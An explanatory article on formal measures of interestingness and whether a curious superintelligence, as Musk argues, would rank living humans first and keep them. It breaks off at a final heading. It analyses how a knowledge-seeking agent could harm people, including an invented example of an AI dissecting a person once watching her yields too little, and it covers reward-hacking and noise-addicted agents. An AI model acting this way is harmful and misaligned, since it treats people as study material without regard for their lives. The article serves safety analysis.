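# Formal measures of interestingness and how highly each ranks living humans

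## Why ask how a measure of interestingness would rank human beings?

An interestingness measure is a formula that scores how much an object or activity is worth a learner's attention. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and the theory of computation have proposed several. Some wanted a robot or program that explores without a person rewarding every useful step. Others wanted to define exactly what separates a rich structure from a dull or random one. The formulas measure quite different things. One scores how far an observation shifts a learner's beliefs, while another involves no learner and uses the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the object.

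An argument by Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, made these formulas relevant to the future of humanity. He hopes that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would keep humanity if it were curious enough, because humans are more interesting than whatever would replace them. This argument ranks humans above the alternatives by interestingness. For each known measure, we can work out, at least roughly, which things rank highest and whether living people are among them.

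### Musk's claim, from 2023 to 2026

Musk set out the idea in July 2023, in an audio talk on Twitter about xAI's goals. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) quotes him as saying that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He said that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together were probably less interesting than people. In a follow-up that Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes, he compared Earth with Mars in the same way and explained why he favoured curiosity. The alternative, as he saw it, was to program morality into the AI explicitly, and then "you have to ask whose morality". Curiosity seemed to avoid that question, and he called it the best thing he could come up with.

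According to Ma (2026), the fullest version dates from 5 February 2026, when Musk gave a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and to John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe. In the transcript from Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, the argument starts from xAI's mission, which is to understand the universe. Understanding requires a mind that exists and is curious. A mind curious about everything in the universe will also be curious about people, including where they will go next. So an AI "trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops", and it would lose that chance if it eliminated humanity. Musk said that these things are probabilities, not certainties. He was also describing an AI that sticks to its mission, and he admitted that a real one might not.

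In 2023 Musk compared humanity with asteroids as they stood, but by 2026 the attraction was a process whose outcome nobody knows. A formula that scores objects by their complexity could support the 2023 statement, but the 2026 one needs a formula that measures what an observer has yet to learn. On the 2026 argument, an AI that had already worked out how humanity develops would also have no reason to keep watching, a weakness the 2023 statement doesn't have.

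Musk's later statements in 2026 add other thoughts but do not undermine the argument. In July he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that his "philosophical conclusion" had shifted from fear to optimism, as The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reported. His mood had changed, but he added no premise. In October he spoke to the biographer Walter Isaacson. In translated excerpts published by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, Musk repeats that a curious AI would foster humanity to see what it becomes, and that a future with people on several planets is far more interesting than a universe without people. He later doubts that anyone could give orders to an AI a million times more intelligent than people, and adds that it would probably not care about us at all. The two remarks are just about compatible,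 since a zoologist may find a beetle fascinating without taking orders from it. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* quotes a milder version of the same doubt from that conversation, "I hope AI is nice to us."

Musk argued from different grounds in a December interview with the magazine Tablet, which the Chinese outlet Huxiu excerpted in translation (虎嗅网, *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026). He said that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, while humans cope well with conditions on Earth, so humans should remain as a last safety backstop. He also praised a proposal he had heard years earlier at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, that an AI should maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. The backstop argument does not depend on humans being interesting, but the Puerto Rico proposal resembles one of the formal measures, empowerment, which is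 roughly a count of what an agent can bring about.

Critics, including the blogger Scott Alexander, dispute the whole idea. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, written within days of the 2023 talk, Alexander doubted both that a curious AI would be safe for people and that anyone could build one to specification.

### What the word "interesting" leaves open

Interestingness has no agreed test, unlike hardness, which can be tested by seeing whether one mineral scratches another. The sentence "humanity is interesting" is therefore neither true nor false until somebody chooses a measure, an observer and a set of alternatives. The observer here is the learning system whose beliefs, skills or options the measure refers to.

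Whether a person ranks above a machine can depend on the measure of interestingness. In one example, a machine tosses a fair coin once a second and prints the result, and a child is learning chess, with only her wins and losses recorded. If the score is how unpredictable the next symbol is, the machine always gets the highest score possible for a two-symbol source. If the score is how fast the observer is getting better at prediction, the machine gets zero, because nobody improves at predicting a fair coin. The child can rank below the machine on the first measure and above it on the second.

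Interestingness depends just as much on the observer. A crossword won't interest a woman who finished it yesterday, but it could occupy her brother for an hour. In the February interview, Musk talked about what is interesting to an AI that studies the universe and also to whoever might be running the universe as a simulation. He speculated that these operators switch off boring simulations, which would make the most interesting outcome the most likely. What entertains them may not inform an AI inside the simulation, and they might find a spectacular extinction very entertaining.

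Musk's own examples of alternatives to humanity are weak. In 2023 he named planets, moons and asteroids. In a video that circulated on X, described in The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, he named gas, dust and asteroids. In February 2026 he named Mars and its rocks, and in October a universe without people. Patel asked whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms. When Musk replied that "we're more interesting than rocks", Patel said that humans might still be less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that humans add variety to a world of identical robots and that an AI would gain little by removing them, but these are separate arguments that the comparison with rocks doesn't support. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained more generally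 that one has to think about maximisation, and not only about how humanity fares against trivial alternatives.

A little notation makes the complaint exact. Write s(x) for the score that some measure, with some observer, gives to a thing x. "Humans are more interesting than rocks" says that

s(person) > s(rock).

An AI that maximises the score looks for the largest s among everything it can find or make. For a person to come first, it has to be true that

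s(person) > s(x) for every other x within the AI's reach.

The fact that a person outranks a rock is almost no evidence that the person ranks first. If the person scores 70, the rock 2 and some device that the AI could build 90, then Musk's sentence is true and the AI still prefers the device. The device belongs in the comparison even if the only choice is between humanity and its absence, because the matter and energy that people use would still exist without them, and an AI could make something out of them. "Not humanity" includes anything the AI could make this way, and a heap of rocks is about the least ambitious option.

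An AI that found the device more interesting than people could still keep both if it had enough resources. People would be at risk from their lower rank only if something ran short, such as energy, space or the AI's own attention. But a safety argument that works only while nothing runs short is much weaker than the one Musk made in 2023.

### Six candidates and three questions

A comparison across measures needs the same entrants each time. These six will do:

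- A living person, going about her life and free to do something that nobody has ever seen her do.
- A recording of that person. It may be as detailed as one likes, but it comes out the same on every playback.
- A simulation of that person, meaning a program that reacts to new situations more or less as she would.
- An engineered rival, which is anything that someone (the AI included) builds or arranges because it scores highly on the measure at low cost.
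- A noise source, such as a radio tuned between stations.
- A rock.

The rock is included because Musk chose it, and it should rank below people on nearly every measure. The noise source reveals whether a formula treats unpredictability as interestingness. The recording and the simulation are difficult comparisons because they may share some or all of what makes the person worth attention. The engineered rival should be the hardest to outrank, since its maker knows the formula and has designed it to score highly. Any high score for people is a by-product, because they came about for other reasons.

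We then ask three questions about every measure. Does a living person score higher than each rival? Does that lead last as the observer learns? Does the person still lead when scores are divided by cost?

An example with invented numbers shows why all three questions are necessary. Suppose a measure gives a person 10 points a day and a machine that generates puzzles 4. After watching both for a year, the observer knows the person's habits and opinions, so her yield drops to 3 points a day, while the machine's new puzzles still earn 4. Suppose instead that her yield never drops, but that she needs 20 units of energy a day and the machine needs 2. She then earns half a point per unit of energy and the machine earns 2, even though her raw score is still higher. Nothing about the real quantities follows from these figures. They show only that, under a given measure, the answer to the question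 about rivals can be yes while the answer to either of the others is no.

A ranking is reliable here if it keeps living people first under every reasonable choice of observer, model, time horizon and resources counted. The observer may know nothing about people at the start or have read everything they ever wrote. The model is the set of hypotheses or the description language that the observer uses to interpret its data, and two observers with the same data but different models can disagree about what is left to learn. The time horizon determines whether a score counts only today's yield or the total over a thousand years. The resources counted might be energy, computing time, or the matter that the AI would otherwise use for something else.

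That definition depends on the word "reasonable", which is imprecise. A choice can fairly be called reasonable if a competent designer could make it for ordinary engineering reasons, without caring how people rank. By this standard, a designer could reasonably choose an observer that discounts the future slightly or not at all, but not one that can only recognise human faces.

This standard is strict, because a measure fails it if people lose under even one reasonable setting. Musk spoke only of probabilities, and a ranking that favours people under most settings would still be good news. But people's safety would then depend on whoever picks the settings, and not on curiosity alone. That person would have to know which settings favour people and make sure that the AI keeps them, which brings back much of the deliberate value-setting that Musk hoped to avoid in 2023. The strict standard tests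 his actual suggestion, that one can ask for a very curious AI and expect humanity to survive as a result.

### Some terms from information theory

When Patel pressed him on robots, Musk said that without humanity "you would then lose the information associated with humanity". Information has a technical meaning in the theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and most of the measures use a few of that theory's terms.

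Probability here means a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly an observer expects something. A waiter who has served a customer for years may give 0.9 to "she will order tea" and 0.1 to "she will order coffee". A new waiter gives each 0.5, and neither waiter is mistaken.

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. The new waiter gets one bit when he hears the order. More generally, an event the observer gave probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so an event with a one-in-eight chance carries three bits.

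*Entropy* is the number of bits that an observer expects, on average, from finding out the answer:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. For the new waiter it is 1 bit. For the old one it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, because he mostly knows already.

*Divergence* (in full, Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of beliefs lies from another:

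D(new‖old) = Σ p_new log₂(p_new / p_old).

Suppose a colleague tips off the new waiter, and his probabilities change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. The order of the two distributions matters, because if he forgot the tip and returned to even odds, the divergence would be about 0.74 bits. If beliefs don't change, the divergence is zero, however improbable the event. Any particular second of radio static is very improbable in its details, but hearing it doesn't change the beliefs of a listener who already knows that it is static.

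*Mutual information* is the number of bits that one thing reveals, on average, about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once the observer knows Y. Let X be the toss of a fair coin and Y the report of a witness who gets it right nine times in ten. Before the report the observer faces 1 bit of entropy and after it 0.47, so the report is worth 0.53 bits. That is the same figure as for the waiter's tip, and this is no coincidence. Mutual information always equals the average divergence between the observer's beliefs after the report and before it.

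A neighbouring theory, which does without degrees of belief, uses the *shortest program* that prints a given string of symbols and then stops. One line of code can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of tosses, because no rule summarises them. The length of the shortest program therefore shows how far a string can be compressed.

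With these terms, we can state every measure in one line. The right-hand column of the table matters most for Musk's claim. Only Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth are properties of the object itself, and even they depend somewhat on the choice of programming language. On all the other measures, "humans are interesting" is partly a statement about someone else: what an observer believes, how fast the observer is improving, or what an agent can do.

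| Measure | In words | A property of |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | How far one observation moves the observer's beliefs, as a divergence of new from old | The observer's beliefs |
| Information gain | The reduction in uncertainty about a hypothesis that an observation brings | The observer's beliefs |
| Learning progress | The rate at which the observer's prediction error or task performance is improving | The observer's improvement |
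| Compression progress | The number of bits by which the observer's shortest known description of its data has shrunk | The observer's improvement |
| Kolmogorov complexity | The length of the shortest program that outputs a given string | The object |
| Logical depth | The running time that a near-shortest program needs to output a given string | The object |
| Empowerment | The greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can send into its own future observations | The agent's options |

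## How much would an ideal Bayesian learner gain from observing people?

An ideal Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever it observes something. For a hypothesis M and an observation D, the rule is

P(M|D) = P(D|M) × P(M) / P(D).

The prior, P(M), is the belief before the observation, and the posterior, P(M|D), is the belief after it. No real machine could run this calculation over every hypothesis worth considering. The idealisation is still a fair test of Musk's hope, because this learner learns anything people can teach as fast as the data allow. Learning this fast raises people's score at the start and lowers it later.

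### Three scores for one observation

*Plain surprise* is the number of bits an event D carries, log₂(1/P(D)), whether or not the observer learns from it. Textbooks often write it as −log₂ P(D).

Two computer scientists, Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, a conference paper of 2005, defined *Bayesian surprise* as the divergence of the posterior from the prior:

S(D) = Σ P(M|D) log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)],

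where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. An improbable observation can leave beliefs where they were, as radio static does. A rash that one patient in a thousand gets with either of two diseases carries about 10 bits of plain surprise, but no Bayesian surprise for a doctor who is deciding between them.

*Information gain* is the entropy of the observer's beliefs before an observation minus their entropy after it. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed using the average gain to measure how much information an experiment provides. Unlike Bayesian surprise, the gain from a single observation can be negative, because some observations leave the observer less certain.

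### Why Bayesian surprise and information gain agree on average

Before it looks, the observer doesn't know which D will come. To get the expected Bayesian surprise, we weight each possible D by its probability:

Σ P(D) Σ P(M|D) log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)].

P(D) × P(M|D) is the joint probability P(M,D), and the logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the expression splits in two:

Σ P(M,D) log₂ P(M|D) − Σ P(M,D) log₂ P(M).

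The first sum is −H(M|D), the average entropy left after the observation with its sign reversed. In the second, adding up over D turns P(M,D) into P(M), and with the minus sign in front the result is H(M), the entropy at the start. Together they make

H(M) − H(M|D) = I(M;D).

The expected information gain is the mutual information between hypothesis and data. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(D) − H(D|M), which is the expected plain surprise minus the surprise from noise that would remain even if the observer already knew the right hypothesis.

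An AI has to choose what to watch next before it sees the data, so it can only go by expected values. The two measures give the same ranking in expectation, so they can be treated as one measure for the question about people.

### A woman who answers yes or no

Suppose an observer asks a woman the same yes/no question every morning, such as whether she will walk to work. She says yes at some fixed rate θ, and the observer initially treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

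Before the first answer, yes and no are equally probable, so either one carries 1 bit of plain surprise. Say she answers yes. Bayes' rule turns the flat prior into a posterior with density 2θ, which leans towards high rates, and the Bayesian surprise is

∫ 2θ log₂(2θ) dθ = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28 bits.

A "no" would have given the same figure. The other 0.72 bits are noise, the average unpredictability that would remain even if the observer knew her rate exactly.

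With the second answer the two measures part. After one yes, the observer expects another with probability 2/3.

| Second answer | Probability | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2/3 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| No | 1/3 | 0.38 | −0.10 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A "no" changes the observer's beliefs a lot and leaves it less sure of her rate than it was the day before. Averaged over the possible answers, though, the change in beliefs equals the reduction in uncertainty, as the derivation requires.

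Over n answers the expected total is

log₂(n+1) + (1/(n+1)) Σ log₂ C(n,k) − n/(2 ln 2),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to place k yeses among n answers and the sum runs from k = 0 to n. The first two terms are the entropy of the whole series of answers, and the last is the noise in it.

| Answers so far | Expected total gain (bits) | Expected gain from the next answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
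| 10 | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2.74 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 4.38 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.36 | 0.0000007 |

The observer learns more from the woman's first hundred answers than from the next nine hundred. A hundred tosses of a coin that the observer knows to be fair carry 100 bits of plain surprise, compared with about 75 for the woman's hundred answers, but the information gain from each toss is zero.

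### How long the gains last

The entropy of a list of distinct hypotheses can't be negative, so the expected gain, H(M) − H(M|D), can't exceed H(M), the observer's initial uncertainty. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives the same limit for a single observation by a learner that starts with equal probabilities. Expected gains from successive observations add up, so the limit also covers the whole series. If the observer only wants to know the woman's rate to the nearest percent, there are 101 possibilities, and it can expect to learn at most log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits, even over a million mornings. An unlucky run of answers could still produce more Bayesian surprise than that by swinging the observer's beliefs back and forth.

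This applies to the 2026 version of Musk's argument, in which an AI keeps humanity to see how it develops. The AI's initial uncertainty about that question limits how much it can expect to learn in total. If that uncertainty is finite, the amount it expects to learn per year must eventually fall towards zero, however fascinating the first centuries are.

A rate that can take any value between 0 and 1 has no finite budget, because pinning it down exactly would take infinitely many digits. Then the total keeps growing, but only logarithmically. The reason is that after n observations the error in an estimate is typically proportional to 1/√n. The observer can therefore tell apart about √n times as many values as it could with one observation, and log₂ √n is half of log₂ n. A model with d separate unknown numbers, or parameters, earns this amount for each of them, so the total grows roughly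 as

(d/2) log₂ n,

provided that n is much larger than d and the observations bear on all the parameters.

A person's score depends heavily on how detailed the observer's model of her is. If the model has d parameters, the next observation after n yields about 0.72 × d/n bits. If the observer loses interest once that falls below a hundredth of a bit, a model with one parameter reaches that point after about 72 observations. With a million parameters it takes 72 million, which is more than two years at one observation a second, and with a trillion it takes over two million years. This is probably the most encouraging result in the Bayesian theory for anyone who shares Musk's hope, because an AI with a detailed model of human minds would find people worth watching for far longer than one that only tracks who walks to work.

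Two things weaken this good news. First, other objects can also have a million unknown parameters, so a richer model doesn't favour people in particular. Second, people have a lot in common, and if most of the parameters are the same for everyone, the observer learns them from the first few people it studies and then learns only individual differences from each later person.

The woman's rate may drift as she grows older or buys a car. An observer tracking a drifting rate never finishes learning, because old answers go out of date. Formally, the quantity to be learned now includes her future states, so the observer's initial uncertainty is much larger. This gives a person an advantage over a rock. It also makes learning harder to separate from noise, since the observer now gains bits by tracking changes that may themselves be random.

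### Random pixels and the noisy television

Itti and Baldi tested their measure against human eye movements. Eight volunteers watched clips from a set of 50, which totaled just over 25 minutes and showed crowded streets by day and night, video games and television broadcasts. Four volunteers saw each clip, and a camera tracked each volunteer's right eye 240 times a second. The recordings contained 10,192 saccades, the quick jumps of the eye from one point to another. At the start of each saccade, a program scored the place where the eye was about to land and compared that score with the scores of places picked at random. The researchers repeated this for six measures, including motion, local entropy and Bayesian surprise.

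Surprise best predicted where viewers looked. It did nearly 20% better than the next-best measure, which was how much a spot stands out, and 60% better than entropy. About 72% of gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average, rising to 84% where all four viewers of a clip chose the same spot.

The program modelled small patches of the image through 72 simple feature detectors and had no representation of people or plots. The result is therefore about what catches the eye, which is very different from what would hold the attention of a mind that studies the universe. The volunteers also watched only recordings, which can surprise a first-time viewer as much as the event itself.

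According to the study, a shower of randomly coloured pixels keeps every feature detector busy but almost immediately stops being surprising, because the observer's beliefs settle on "random". Machines that seek plain surprise or prediction error lack this protection, and their designers call the resulting failure the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for whatever it predicts badly will watch television static for ever, because static is unpredictable. In the best-known demonstration, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze, and it badly slowed an agent driven by prediction error.

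Aslanides and colleagues had already compared such agents in small simulated mazes. One tile in the maze gave a reward at random, with a probability of 3/4. Two of the agents sought improbable observations, and once they found this tile they stayed there, because it was the only unpredictable thing left. Agents of this type can get "hooked on noise". A third agent sought information gain. In one version of the maze, the only unknown was the tile's location. Once the agent found the tile, every action was worth exactly zero to it, so it moved at random. In a maze with more unknowns, the same agent ignored the rewards and had explored over 90% of the tiles by step 440.

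An information-seeker that has finished learning wanders at random, with no reason to be careful even though it has no hostile aim. People who live near such an AI would be safe only if its random choices happened to be harmless.

In more recent work, researchers accept that information gain keeps a learner from getting stuck on a noisy television, and ask how much computation it requires. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, compare the main measures and note that information gain, like the compression progress they favour, subsides once there is nothing new to learn from an object. But a learner finds out how much it gained only after learning, so it has to predict the gain to choose well. The computation needed for the ideal prediction grows exponentially with the number of steps the learner looks ahead. Real systems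 would use a learned guess instead, which can be wrong about which sources are noise, so an approximate version of the ideal agent could still get stuck on the television.

### Agents that seek nothing but knowledge

The theory of *knowledge-seeking agents* studies what an AI would do if curiosity were its only goal. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed the first such agent. It is related to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives simpler ones a higher prior, and seeks reward. Orseau removed the reward, so his agent needs no teacher and tries only to explore its world completely.

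His agent sought improbable observations, which works as long as the world contains no chance. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that seeking improbable observations and seeking information come to the same thing in deterministic environments. In random ones the first kind of agent gets distracted. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, therefore designed a successor, KL-KSA, that maximises expected information gain. Simplified a little, the value of a plan to this agent is

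V = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)].

Here ν is a possible environment, w(ν) is the agent's current belief in it, e is a series of observations the plan might produce, and ξ is the average of all the environments' predictions, weighted by belief. A plan scores well if the environments predict different observations from it.

Orseau and colleagues showed that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, restate an earlier result that knowledge-seeking agents' behaviour approaches the best possible in any deterministic computable world. They add that there may be no ordinary program that can compute the ideal plan. A program can get arbitrarily close to it, but there is no way to tell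 how close it has come.

One argument in this literature gives Musk some support. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. An agent that seeks reward uses the box to show itself the maximum reward, and agents that seek a fixed goal or correct predictions use it too. A knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn about the outside world from data it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it takes an interest in every part of its environment. They offer arguments rather than formal proofs, and their knowledge-seeker is of the early type suited to a deterministic world. Still, their argument is some reason to think that a curious AI would study the world outside itself.

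An agent that values learning about the outside world may still harm what it studies. Every symbol in the formula for V stands for a belief or a prediction, and none refers to the condition of the thing under study. Two plans that teach the agent equally much therefore have equal value, even if one kills the subject. The theorem about traps protects the agent's future learning, and a person's death isn't a trap in that sense because the agent can still study everything else.

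If the agent kills a woman it is observing, it loses whatever it could still have learned from her, but this loss protects her only to a degree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that watching her yields half a bit a day and that dissecting her brain would yield 50 bits at once and nothing afterwards. An agent that plans 30 days ahead compares 15 bits with 50 and dissects her. An agent that plans a year ahead compares about 180 bits with 50 and watches her. But it can learn even more by watching first and dissecting her once the daily yield has dropped, which it does, according to the theory, if the budget is finite. A long horizon therefore delays the dissection, perhaps by a great deal, but doesn't remove it from the plan.

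KL-KSA learns to predict the results of actions it hasn't taken, so it could eventually know the outcome of the dissection without performing it. But the theorem doesn't restrict which experiments the agent performs while it is still learning. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a reward-seeking agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment will, under an assumption about the real one, end up destroyed or incapacitated. The guarantee requires the agent to keep trying things it has good reason to avoid. The result concerns harm to the agent itself, but an agent that takes such risks with itself is unlikely to spare bystanders by default.

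### Systems that choose research questions by surprise

Since 2025, Bayesian surprise has had a practical use close to what Musk describes, a machine that decides for itself what is worth finding out. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model a dataset and no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, asks the model several times whether it is true, and writes and runs code to test it. It then repeats the question several times with the result included. The counts of "true" go into the same formula as the woman's yeses, with the same uniform prior, and the Bayesian surprise is the divergence between the model's beliefs before and after the test. The search earns a reward only if the model's belief crosses the midpoint, from probably true to probably false or the reverse.

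On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses per dataset, the system found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. About two-thirds of its surprises also surprised human judges with science degrees. When the researchers instead guided the search by asking the language model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, the share that surprised the judges was between 11% and 21%.

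All four ways of searching scored almost the same, between 0.73 and 0.76, when people rated how interesting the hypotheses were. Bayesian surprise matched human surprise well in this study, but it brought no particular gain in what the judges called interesting. This is a reason to doubt that a machine with this reward would share human taste.

A follow-up paper, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), found a fault in the original system. The system compared every result with the language model's initial beliefs, so it could be rewarded repeatedly for variations on a single discovery. Runs of 200 hypotheses had produced 85 surprises on average. That number fell by about 37% when the researchers showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before it stated its prior. Experts in neuroscience and social science judged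 that earlier findings were already informative about 25% to 30% of the supposed surprises.

Correcting the reward did not by itself change how many real surprises the search found. The system improved, by about 31%, only after the researchers made it skip hypotheses that its earlier findings had settled and prefer ones unlike any it had tested. A system tuned this way moves on from a subject once it has the main results. Many of the datasets are about people, including their mortgages, fertility and extramarital affairs, but everything surprising the system finds about people comes from tables of recorded data, not direct observation.

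### The six candidates before costs

The table ranks the candidates by expected information gain per observation, for an observer with a rich model of behaviour.

| Candidate | To an observer new to it | After long study |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered rival | As high as its maker can arrange, up to 1 bit per yes/no answer | High for as long as its maker has provided for |
| Living person | High | Lower, but above zero if she keeps changing |
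| Simulation | About the same as the person, if it is faithful | Falls as the person's does, or faster |
| Recording | About the same as watching the person, while it is new | Zero |
| Noise source | A few bits about its statistics | Zero |
| Rock | Low | Near zero |

Living people do well on this measure against the candidates Musk had in mind. They score higher than the rock and the static, and in the long run higher than the recording, because a replay can't change the beliefs of an observer that remembers it. A simulation could score nearly as high as a living person, depending on what its makers knew about that person.

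The engineered rival is a sealed list of a billion yes/no entries, which someone filled in by tossing a coin and which a machine reads out one at a time. If the list's contents are among the things the observer wants to know, every entry yields a full bit, the most that any yes/no answer can give. By comparison, the woman's first answer yielded 0.28 bits and her hundred-and-first 0.007. At one entry a second, the list lasts almost 32 years.

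A coin tossed live could produce the same series of answers and yield no information gain. The only difference is whether the observer's hypotheses include the individual entries or just the rate of yeses. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that researchers measure information gain over hidden variables as well as over fixed hypotheses. A competent designer could have ordinary reasons for either choice. A laboratory that sequences genomes, for instance, treats every letter as a separate fact to learn. An observer whose hypotheses covered the position of every atom would have more to learn from a mountain than from everyone in a village.

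## Would people stay interesting to a learner that values its own improvement?

The sealed list of coin tosses outscored a living person because an ideal Bayesian learner may want to know every entry. A learner that values its own improvement has no use for the list, since reading a million entries wouldn't help it predict the next one. This learner stays interested only in things it is still getting better at, so it would lose interest in noise almost at once. People would interest it at first, but improvement at nearly anything slows with practice, so the question is how long that interest would last.

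### Learning progress

A program can estimate its *learning progress* by averaging its recent errors and subtracting the result from the average a little earlier:

LP(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t).

Here ē(t) is the average error over a stretch that ends at time t, and τ is the time between the two averages being compared. Suppose a program tries to predict what a neighbour will do. It gets her bedtime wrong 2% of the time and the coin she tosses before breakfast wrong half the time. Neither rate has changed since last month, so its progress on both is zero. Its error on her chess openings has fallen from 40% to 25%, which is progress of 0.15, so it will spend its time on those. Behaviour the program has mastered and behaviour it can't learn to predict should both score zero, because further study of either is wasted.

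*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) dates rewards for prediction error to 1990 and rewards for improvements in the predictor to 1991. The first kind leaves a learner open to the noisy-TV problem. Building a working robot that used the second kind took longer. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) reviews the early attempts. One of Schmidhuber's systems, in a simulated grid, compared its error on a situation just before and just after experiencing it. This helped it learn faster, even with pure noise in parts of the grid, but chance can easily distort a comparison based on one experience. Other designs compared all recent errors with all slightly older ones. A robot built that way is rewarded for switching from a hard activity to an easy one, because its average error falls even though it has learned nothing.

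Oudeyer and his colleagues built a robot that grouped similar experiences into regions, kept a separate list of errors for each region, and chose the action with the greatest expected progress in reducing them. It typically measured progress by comparing the average of about 25 recent errors with the same average 15 errors earlier. They put the robot, a Sony AIBO robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy that it could bite and another that it could bash. It could turn its head, bash, or crouch and bite, but it had no built-in information about which action worked on which toy. In the run they describe most fully, it first acted at random, then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit at everything around it and bashed without looking at the toys. Later it bit the right toy, and finally it bashed the other one.

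A run on the real robot took most of a day, so the researchers built a simulation from its recorded actions and ran it 200 times. Nobody had programmed biting or bashing as a goal, but every run reached a period of repeated successful biting and 78% reached a period of successful bashing. The full sequence, from looking around to hitting both targets, appeared in 34% of runs.

The learner's interests were temporary, which is worrying for anyone hoping to hold its attention. The dog went back to biting once, but otherwise it moved on. It also looked only one step ahead, which the researchers chose for simplicity, and a more far-sighted learner might be more patient. People mainly disturbed the experiment, since anyone walking past could set off the infrared sensor. In an earlier paper, *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) gave social partners a larger role. They put a robot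 among objects that communicated and objects that didn't, to explore the hypothesis that children discover communication through the same kind of play. If the hypothesis is right, someone who responds is good to practise on, at least until the learner has learned to communicate.

### Compression progress

*Compression progress* counts the bits that an observer saves by finding a shorter description of its data. A thousand of the woman's daily yes-or-no answers about walking to work take 1,000 bits to write out. The observer then notices that she says yes nine days in ten. A code based on this pattern needs about 469 bits, plus perhaps 10 to state the rate, so the observer saves about 520. Later it finds that she walks unless it rains. Combined with weather records it already has, a rule of perhaps 30 bits now reproduces all thousand answers, which saves another 450. After that almost nothing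 is left to save, so the answers are boring by this measure.

No new answer arrived during any of this. An ideal Bayesian learner would have drawn both conclusions immediately, but a real one has limited computing time, so it can keep finding patterns in old data for years. Compression progress therefore gives recordings a higher score than information gain does. Schmidhuber builds this into his design for a curious machine, whose first rule is "store everything." He estimates a lifetime of human sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second for at most about three billion seconds. That comes to some 38 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard disks.

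He also claims that compression progress explains both curiosity and beauty. In his theory, a thing is more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits the observer needs to encode it, given what it already knows. An observer that stores faces as deviations from a typical face will find a face close to the type beautiful, because there is little to add. Interestingness is the speed at which the number of bits is falling:

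interestingness ∝ −d/dt (bits needed to encode the data at time t).

A learner that values its own improvement would be bored by a room that is always dark, which is easy to encode from the start, and by a screen of white noise, which stays hard to encode, because it can't get better at encoding either one. Newton's law of gravity was a discovery in this sense because it did improve the encoding, using one short formula to shorten the description of every falling apple on record.

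Schmidhuber extends the account to music, jokes and mathematics. Its predictions about curiosity can be tested on robots and human volunteers, but he supports its claims about beauty mostly with illustrations. He also excludes some pleasures, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that recalls a first kiss. Even if he is right about beauty, it gives people little protection, because an AI with a superb model of human beings could encode each new person in very few bits and would then find us beautiful but uninteresting.

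### How people choose what to learn

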